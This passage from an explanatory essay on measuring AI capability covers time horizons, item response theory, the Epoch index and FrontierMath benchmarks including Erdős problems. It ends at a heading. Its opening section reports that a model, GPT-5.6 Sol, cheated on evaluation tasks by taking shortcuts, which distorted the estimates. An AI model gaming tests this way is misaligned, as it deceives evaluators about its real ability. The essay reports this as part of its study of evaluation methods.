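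### When a model cheats

Scoring decisions can matter far more than the choice of curve. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

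The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas METR's alternative curves changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. If the model could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

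METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems in software and research. Adding harder tasks would not have helped if the model could cheat on those too. METR believes that the evaluation prompts and the exact wording of task instructions affect how often models cheat, so evaluators who add tasks need to keep the rules consistent across the old and new parts of a suite.

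### Inferring difficulty from results

The alternative curves still rest on the assumption that human time is the right measure of a task's difficulty. Fithian and his colleague Drew Nguyen relaxed this assumption with item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. A student who correctly answers a question that most others miss has probably shown more ability than one who answers an easy question. But examiners can tell which questions are hard only from students' results, so item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together.

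In the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, the probability of success p depends only on the gap between ability a and difficulty d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. A computer can start with rough guesses for all the abilities, find the difficulties that best explain who passed which task, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This doesn't require human completion times. But the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slope.

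Nguyen and Fithian applied the method to 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They then connected the scale to human time by modelling each task's difficulty as

d = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Here t is the task's human time and f is the conversion function. The family effect captures what makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect captures what is specific to one task. METR's standard method corresponds to a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that could bend but not fall as tasks get longer.

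Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for similarity between a system's repeated runs of the same task. Under METR's formula, about 60% of sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if the runs were independent, but the actual figure was 83%. They therefore treat extra runs of a task as partly redundant, while METR treats them as independent when fitting its standard curve.

### The conversion function

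The fitted conversion function is close to a straight line over most of METR's range, but it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. There, tasks that take people ten times as long are only slightly harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

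Suppose difficulty rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in human time, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2 units. An AI system with a 3-minute horizon then must improve by 0.2 units to reach 30 minutes, but another 0.2 units takes it only to 48 minutes. The horizon jumps and then slows down even though the system's ability has grown steadily.

The bend mostly changes the estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves are almost the same as the shared-slope logistic curve, so the length of the newest horizons remains uncertain under the spline. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

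To test the spline, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each formula on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting tasks and families. The baseline was the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12 scores. Both the full model and a simpler version of the spline beat this baseline on all 12. The improvement came mostly from systems in the middle of the range, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

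METR had also tried splines in March, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and these predicted less well than the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because it was shared across systems. Similar performance on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks is much stronger evidence of a bend in the curve when it appears in 26 systems than when it appears in one.

The cause of the flat stretch is less clear. It could reflect software work itself. It could also result from how METR chose its tasks, since it begins near the task length at which the suite switches from one collection to another. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. If either assumption fails in that range, another suite might have no bend there, or a bend somewhere else.

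This matters for adding longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect newly built tasks of more than 30 hours to follow the same line, because the function could flatten or steepen beyond the measured range, which would greatly affect forecasts. A method that assumes a straight line can't reveal such a change. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time alongside the horizons. The plot would show whether difficulty rises clearly relative to the scatter around the curve, and whether it rises at a constant rate. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes appendices on estimating difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon.

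### Scales without human time

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' abilities without converting them into hours. They chose the zero and unit of the ability scale to match METR's plot as closely as possible. The leading systems' abilities then fit METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did.

The two plots differ little because the conversion from ability to the logarithm of time is close to a straight line, and a straight-line conversion only changes the labels on the axis. METR's formula assumes a straight line, but a system's estimated ability depends on its results on all 228 tasks, so the bend between 2 and 30 minutes barely affects that estimate. METR's plot is therefore a good record of how systems compare in ability on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

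If hours aren't necessary for comparing systems, evaluators can include tests that no person has taken or could pass. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and applied it to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They used the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

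where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s the benchmark's slope. This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. Ho and colleagues used average scores because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. One disadvantage is that splitting a benchmark into two halves would give the same questions twice the influence.

Epoch AI fixes its capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points. A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models of similar ability,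 but only within a narrow range.

In item response theory, an information curve plots how precisely a test measures ability at each level. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* plots the standard error instead, and a comment under it explains that information is the inverse square of that error. Under the logistic formula, information is proportional to s² × p(1 − p). By this formula, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information as WeirdML for a model whose capability equals the difficulty, but WeirdML gives about 40% more for a model 20 points higher. A suite meant to last several years needs information over a wide range, which evaluators can get by including many tasks at different levels of difficulty.

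### Linking an old test to a harder one

Suppose an old test and a harder new one have the same slope, with the unit of ability chosen so that the slope is 1. System A scored 50% on the old test, and its developer withdrew the system before the new test existed. System B scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. System C scores 50% on the new test and never took the old one.

B's log-odds on the old test are ln 9, or 2.2, so B's ability is 2.2 units above that test's difficulty. By the same calculation, B's ability is 2.2 units below the new test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 4.4 units harder than the old one, and C is 4.4 units more able than A, even though A and C took no test in common. Without B's results, evaluators would know only that A and C each scored 50% on different tests. If the slopes differ, evaluators need at least two systems of different ability that took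 both tests to compare the slopes.

Shared tasks can connect results in the same way that shared systems do. OpenAI has withdrawn the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so nobody can run it on new tasks. But its results on the old tasks still exist, so evaluators can place any new system that attempts those tasks on the same scale. If the new system also attempts much harder tasks, they can then add those tasks to the scale too. Discarding the old tasks would break this connection for every system that evaluators can no longer run, which is the strongest reason to widen a suite's range of difficulty instead of replacing its tasks.

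The connection is precise only when the shared systems score in the middle of the range. In the example, changing each of B's scores by half a percentage point moves the estimated gap between the tests by only about 0.1 units. If B had scored 99.5% and 0.5%, the gap would be 10.6 units, and the same half-point changes could reduce it to 9.2. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

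MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam are hard to connect directly for this reason, even though many models have been tested on both. Leading models score close to the maximum on MMLU, while the models used to screen Humanity's Last Exam scored close to zero on it. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index corrects scores for random guessing and, where the share of faulty questions is known, for the highest score a model could achieve. If we apply this correction to MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and about 6.5% of questions contain errors, a score of 88% corresponds to odds of 11 to 1 and a score of 93% to odds of 136 to 1. Lowering the share of faulty questions by half a percentage point, to 6%, would halve the second figure to 68 to 1.

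Tests of intermediate difficulty solve this problem because they can connect very easy tasks to very hard ones through a series of links. A model that scores 70% on one test and 30% on the next provides a good link between them. A suite with tasks at every level has these links built in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a wider range of benchmark difficulties makes its estimates more precise, and that Epoch added older benchmarks for this purpose. A commenter under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* had suggested including saturated benchmarks so that the index could extend back before 2023.

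The links seem reasonably robust. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the yearly gain of the leading models had a median of 0.54 units (95% range 0.43 to 0.64), compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. They also found that models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies use in their announcements than on benchmarks the companies don't report, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

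### Tasks that every system fails

Evaluators can't use the method to estimate a task's difficulty until some system solves it at least occasionally. If the best system fails a task six times out of six, evaluators can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 39%. In the Rasch model, this puts the task's difficulty at least 0.4 units above the system's ability. A hundred failures in a row would rule out a rate above 3% and raise the minimum to 3.5 units if the runs were independent, but METR's data suggest they are not. No number of failures gives an upper limit on difficulty, so the same record could come from a task that next year's systems will solve or from one that no system ever will.

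Nguyen and Fithian's model can still estimate the difficulty of a task that every system fails. It combines the AI results with the difficulty they would expect from the task's human time, and for such a task the estimate comes mostly from that expected difficulty. Plotting the estimate against human time would therefore seem to confirm the conversion function between the two, because the estimate already assumes it. If no person has finished the task either, the human time is also an expert's guess.

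Epoch's method has a similar weakness. Its formula can't handle exact zeros, so the method treats a score of 0% as 0.1%. The estimated difficulty of a benchmark that every model fails therefore depends partly on this choice. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well, and their error bars for these benchmarks are much wider.

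The problem goes away if later systems begin to succeed. Once a system solves a task in 20 or 30% of its attempts, evaluators can estimate the task's difficulty and use earlier systems' failures on it to compare those systems with the new one. Evaluators can therefore add very hard tasks before any system can solve them, as long as they keep the full record of failures and don't treat the early difficulty estimates as measurements.

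### One scale for different abilities

Rating ability with a single number means assuming that a system that is better at one kind of task is better at the others too, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If all the hard tasks in a suite are coding problems and the easy ones are more varied, a company could seem to take the lead at the top of the scale only because the tasks there all test coding.

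People fit even less well on the same scale as AI systems. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty suits both. It models four abilities instead of one. More abilities allow a better description, but evaluators would need easy, intermediate and hard tasks to connect the scale for each one. To place a new hard task, they would also need to know which abilities it requires.

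### What exponential growth means without hours

To make capability scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85. They give the conversion

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

on their original scale, where C is 1.60 for the March 2023 GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, close to METR's figures. At 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that horizons double about every four months. Ho and colleagues also extrapolate to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a horizon of 17 weeks. This requires the relation between capability and hours to continue far beyond the data they fitted it to, which is the assumption that Nguyen and Fithian warn about.

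Without a conversion, the scores have no unit that would make "exponential growth" meaningful. Suppose a model's capability rises from 1 to 2 to 3 in successive years, which is linear growth. Another analyst could report 2 raised to the power of each score, giving 2, 4 and 8, and call the growth exponential. Both scales rank the models the same way and predict the same test results, as long as each analyst adjusts the formula to match their scale.

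Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about how much AI has improved requires an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show that one system is better than another, but a small rise in score could mean a large improvement in ability, and a large rise could mean a small improvement.

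Item response theory offers a partial answer, because its formula fixes the size of the steps. Under the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as much capability as going from 50% to 60%. But Ho and colleagues found that a straight line between 0% and 100%, on which both improvements are equal, fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864, so the equal steps come from the analyst's choice of formula. Although hours have a fixed length, equal ratios of hours don't represent equal gains in ability either, because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

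Changes in speed are easier to interpret than speed itself, because they don't depend on the zero and unit the analyst chooses. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio would be the same if Anthropic set GPT-5 at 1,000 instead of 150, but treating it as a change in the speed of progress requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point further down. Evaluators can test part of this assumption by checking whether the estimated speed-up remains when they use a different success curve and a different set of hard benchmarks.

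Even on a fixed scale, noise can look like a change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they ran the same kind of test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

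## Benchmarks that already contain problems no person has solved

To measure AI systems beyond the range of human ability, evaluators have to collect tasks that people can't do and grade the answers. Several benchmarks now reach or pass the limit of human ability. Most are in mathematics, where a computer can sometimes check an answer that no person has found.

### A rule that keeps tasks within human reach

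The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately kept ARC-AGI-2, its set of visual puzzles, within human ability by including only puzzles that at least two people have solved. This rule excludes impossible puzzles and most faulty ones, so AI systems rarely fail because of a flaw in the puzzle.

The rule also removes hard puzzles. If ten people try each candidate, a puzzle that half of all people can solve has a 99% chance of being accepted, one that 10% can solve has a 26% chance, and one that 1% can solve has a 0.4% chance. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, filtered out questions that AI systems could answer. The foundation couldn't extend the range of difficulty just by restoring the rejected puzzles, because some of them are broken and the rule doesn't distinguish those from very hard ones.

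### Known answers that few people can check

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose writers know the answers. Epoch AI added it to three easier tiers in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that most of the writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into a question with an answer that a computer can check. The tier began with 50 questions, and Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

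AI systems solved all the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems within 14 months of the benchmark's launch. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. On a corrected version released in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. These scores come from 41 private problems, so Astra solved 40 and led Fable 5 by three. In September, Astra solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

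The available evidence on human performance comes from the easier tiers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a competition at MIT in which about 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, better than the average team but worse than all the teams' correct answers combined. Each team had less than 12 minutes per question, or at most about an hour of combined work by its members. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, so the result reflects the time limit more than what people can solve.

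Few people can check problems like these, so mistakes survived for a long time. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another, and Epoch adjusted earlier scores. OpenAI then found more errors than expected in its own testing. Epoch began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them. By 11 May, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

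The final count of problems with errors was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the update but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, so the errors had distorted the trend in scores more than comparisons between models.

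If all 19 Tier 4 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no system could have scored above 62% on the original set, however able it was. Nobody could have seen this ceiling while the best score was 13%. By September 2026, at least one system had matched every answer key, which is good evidence that the keys are now right, but by then the tier could no longer distinguish the best systems.

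A question with a short answer can also be easier than the research behind it. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, told 量子位 that AI systems previously found numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. If a system can guess an answer from a pattern in small cases, the weeks a specialist spent proving it are a poor measure of how hard the problem is for AI.

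OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. When GPT-5 Pro was tested, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so the results give no sign that the access helped.

### Sixty-eight open problems

For a harder benchmark, Epoch turned to problems without known answers. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a person's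 solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

There are no timed human attempts at these problems. The evidence that people find them hard is that mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades, publishing partial results, and that Erdős offered money for some. The first problem on the website dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has n members, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. Mathematicians had found sets in which this fraction is about 0.22, but nobody had found sets that push it towards zero or proved that it must stay above some positive number.

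AI systems have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program called Comparator rebuilds the submission in isolation and rejects any proof that changes the statement, redefines its terms or adds assumptions. This prevents the kind of cheating that spoiled METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

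Under these rules, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
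| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and failed every time. Others have since made faster progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI that month. AI systems and people had therefore solved 3%, 7% or 25% of the set within about two months of its publication, depending on whose attempts and budgets count.

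The official scores alone barely separate Astra from the other models. Two successes in 68 tasks are consistent with a true success rate from 0.4% to 10%, and zero successes are consistent with a rate up to about 4%. The repeated attempts are better evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, which shows that its two successes in the official run were not luck.

The zeros are also partly a result of how Bloom chose the problems. People had been trying AI systems on Erdős problems throughout 2026, and any success before August removed that problem from the list of open ones. Older models therefore had to score close to zero, as on Humanity's Last Exam. The set also had to exclude problems 146 and 183, which Bloom counts among the famous ones, because OpenAI announced on 1 August that an early version of Astra had solved them. He estimates that AI had already solved three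 to five Erdős problems of this calibre. A set drawn from the January list of open problems would probably have included some of them and given a fairer picture of progress over the year.

### Grading without a human solver

Each way of grading restricts which tasks can enter a suite. Formal proof is the most reliable, and Lean can check a disproof as well as a proof, so a false conjecture is still a usable task. But evaluators must be able to write the statement in Lean with existing definitions, which limits the method to mathematics and some areas of computer science. Within mathematics, it favours problems that need little background. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result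 that the paper could cite. A system might find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing it in Lean, so low scores could reflect the cost of formalising a proof.

A valid Lean proof helps only if the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians intended. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of claimed results on 372 problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Epoch used AI to formalise the statements in its own set, and Bloom reviewed them. Such a review is feasible for 68 conjectures but much harder for thousands.

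Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 of these, each with its own checking program. A mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). The format excludes most open problems, which require a general proof. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, which gives a rough idea of how much a suite of checkable objects would miss. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. Epoch estimates that for 10% to 40% of the problems the object doesn't exist, so no system can pass them.

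Planted answers, which the question writer knows in advance from having arranged the data, can also be used outside mathematics. For example, a biologist could switch off one gene in a dish of cells, publish only the measurements and ask which gene it was. Evaluators could grade the replies even if nobody were able to solve the problem. However, the measurements may not contain enough information to identify the gene, which would make the question impossible. The method also excludes real discoveries, since somebody already knows the result, and it favours puzzles that are easy to create but hard to solve. An extreme case is multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors.

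Anthropic's biology benchmark BioMysteryBench includes questions that a small panel of human experts could not answer. These questions help widen the range of difficulty, but the panel's failure is weak evidence that a question is beyond human ability, since an expert with a different speciality might find it easy. The failure also doesn't show whether the data contain a subtle signal or no signal at all. If a system repeatedly found the planted answer through sound analysis, that would show the signal is there, but a single correct answer might be a guess.

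Evaluators don't need to know a correct answer if the task is to improve a score, such as a program's speed. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends such tasks because they can remain useful after systems pass the human baseline. One of its examples is PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can train other models. The best result at the time was 51.1%. But a success curve requires a threshold for success. METR sets it at human performance, and above that level evaluators have to choose their own. Making a nearly perfect program 10% faster may be harder than doubling the speed of a poor one. These tasks also suit systems that can try thousands of small changes and keep whatever raises the score, so a suite built from them would overstate ability at work where progress is hard to measure.

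Evaluators could also score answers by waiting for the outcome. A system might predict which of 20 new alloys will be strongest, and a laboratory would test them afterwards. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so it can't be in the training data. But somebody has to observe the outcome, preferably soon. If that takes five years, the system being scored will be five years old. Chance also matters more here. Picking at random would identify the strongest alloy one time in 20, and a good plan can fail because of events no planner could foresee. Evaluators would need many predictions of the same kind to estimate a success rate, which rules out most large, unique projects.

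Expert referees can grade work that fits none of these formats, and can reward a good argument that would be tedious to formalise. In the second round of a project called First Proof, described by Adamczewski and Bloom, 30 referees judged 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. The ten problems came from the contributors' own research. The contributors had already solved them, which guarantees that solutions exist, but had not published the solutions. Seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. But experts have to grade again for each new system, and they can grade only work they understand.

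### Why problems stay unsolved

A problem can be unsolved because it is hard, because few people have tried it, because its statement is faulty or because no solution exists. The cause matters for a benchmark because the first competent system to try a neglected problem may solve it, while an impossible problem will always count as a failure.

AI had many of its early successes because people had neglected the problems. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and that straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also questioned how hard people had previously tried to solve the problems AI solved early on. By contrast, many mathematicians had studied Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture.

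The number of serious attempts helps separate hard problems from neglected ones. Suppose half the open problems in a field are easy enough that 30% of serious attempts succeed, and half are so hard that only 1% do. Among the problems that have survived one attempt, 41% are easy. Among those that have survived ten, only 3% are. This assumes the attempts are independent, but mathematicians often try the same ideas, so ten failures may be weaker evidence of difficulty than this calculation implies. Nobody keeps a record of failed attempts, but published partial results are a reasonable substitute.

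Faulty statements are common even on curated lists. One system appeared to settle Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of a set of numbers, but "density" has several meanings. The system had disproved one version of the problem and proved another, and a third is still open. When one number covered several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Another curator might have chosen an easier version and made the problem look easier.

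Whether a task is possible can depend on which answers the evaluators accept. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture about subset sums by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. If a benchmark had included this conjecture and accepted only proofs, no system could have passed that task. Accepting disproofs as well solves most of this problem, but some statements may be neither provable nor disprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, and nobody knows whether the Erdős set contains any.

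The trend in scores can be misleading when problems are unsolved for different reasons. For example, a benchmark might have 100 unsolved problems, of which 30 are neglected, 50 are hard and 20 are impossible. Systems might quickly reach 30%, stay there for some time, then rise slowly to 80% and stop. A reader who assumed that all 100 problems were equally difficult would see rapid progress, a plateau and a final limit to AI ability, even though the systems might have improved steadily throughout.

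This is also why success rates on different lists of open problems can't be compared directly. *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones. Astra's rate on Bloom's selection is similar, at 3%, but those problems are much harder.

### How much the systems were allowed to spend

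Computing budgets affect AI results as much as time limits affect human ones. Astra's solution to the 1931 problem shows how arbitrary a budget cut-off can be. Epoch ran the benchmark before it knew Astra's prices, so it calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra solved the problem during that run, but the solution cost $405 at Astra's real prices, which was over the budget, so Epoch removed it from the score. If OpenAI had charged 26% less, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 instead of 2 with the same output.

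If an attempt fails after spending $300, evaluators know only that it would have needed more than $300 to succeed. They could still estimate the typical cost of solving a problem with survival analysis, as they can with human solution times. The logarithm of cost has a spread of 0.66 across the six solutions to problem 74, not far from the 0.78 that METR found for the times of different people on one task. Six attempts with varying settings are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a single run gives only a rough estimate of a problem's cost. Prices also change every year, so evaluators would have to record the amount of computation as well as the cost in dollars.

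Larger budgets find more solutions. Increasing the number of solved conjectures from two to five cost more than $220,000 in total, eleven times as much as the official run, though some of that money went on solving the same problems again. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* discusses evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once rises with the logarithm of the number of runs. If this continued indefinitely, any model would eventually solve every problem. Epoch tested this in October 2025 with 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath and did not find the whole benchmark within reach. A suite should report success at several fixed budgets so readers can see how much of an improvement comes from spending more.

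Announced results usually leave out the cost of failures. Astra's two official solutions cost $465 together, or about $230 each, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution when the 66 failed attempts are included. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra and valued the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000. TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed the company had also tried other major problems without success. Without the number and cost of those failures, nobody can calculate a success rate.

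*New Math from OpenAI* (TheZvi, 2026) reports that, for the October release, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. If all 372 claims hold up, the success rate is about 9%, though some of the results settle only special cases. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difficulty of the problems and the effort spent on each may both have changed, so the drop is not a sign that the model was weaker.

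The date on which AI first solves a problem can also be misleading. One of the ten results OpenAI announced was that a type of infinite group called non-sofic exists. Users then got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove it in an ordinary chat. Knowing that such groups exist was a valuable hint, so this doesn't prove that the older models could have solved the problem unaided, but it's possible that they could have and nobody had asked. To measure a trend, evaluators need to run old and new systems on the same problems with the same budget before any solution is public, as Epoch did with its five models.

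### Whether any of these sets is a sample

None of these benchmarks is a random sample from a defined population of tasks, so their scores measure performance only on the tasks they contain. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles written for the benchmark and filtered by whether people could solve them, and Tier 4 consists of questions that invited mathematicians chose to write.

FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to sampling, because Bloom's list of 652 open problems can serve as a sampling frame. But he chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from that list by judgement, and he calls the choice very personal and subjective. Seven concern one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea might settle all seven. Three others give incompatible answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving any one would disprove the other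 two. The set therefore contains fewer than 68 independent tasks. Epoch AI's announcement also warns against treating it as a sample of all fields of mathematics. Erdős problems could make AI look unusually strong, since Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes them as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes.

Epoch could turn the set into a proper sample of the open problems at moderate cost. Bloom's 68 conjectures cover 65 of the 652 open problems. Epoch could keep these as one stratum and draw 50 of the other 587 at random, counting each drawn problem as 11.7 problems. If a system solved 2 of Bloom's problems and 15 of the random ones, its estimated success rate on the whole list would be (2 + 15 × 11.7) / 652, or about 27%. The extra problems would cost $15,000 per system at $300 each, and someone would have to write their statements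 in Lean.

The random problems would also help fill the gap in difficulty between Tier 4 and Bloom's set. Astra solved almost everything in Tier 4 and almost nothing in Bloom's set, and the other models tested on both scored zero on Bloom's. No system has yet scored in the middle of the range on both, so evaluators can't say how far apart the two sets are in difficulty. Many of the remaining Erdős problems should be easier than the ones Bloom chose, and unpublished research problems like those of First Proof probably also fall between the two sets. A combined suite would cover mathematics from questions that specialists have answered to questions that nobody has, but it wouldn't measure how well AI systems do other kinds of work.

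## Arguments about the trend beyond the human range

Nobody has yet measured a trend on tasks that people can't do, so predictions about it rest on theory. Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially once they pass a certain length. Others expect growth to stay exponential or slow down. They disagree mainly about what makes a very long task difficult.

### The infinite horizon

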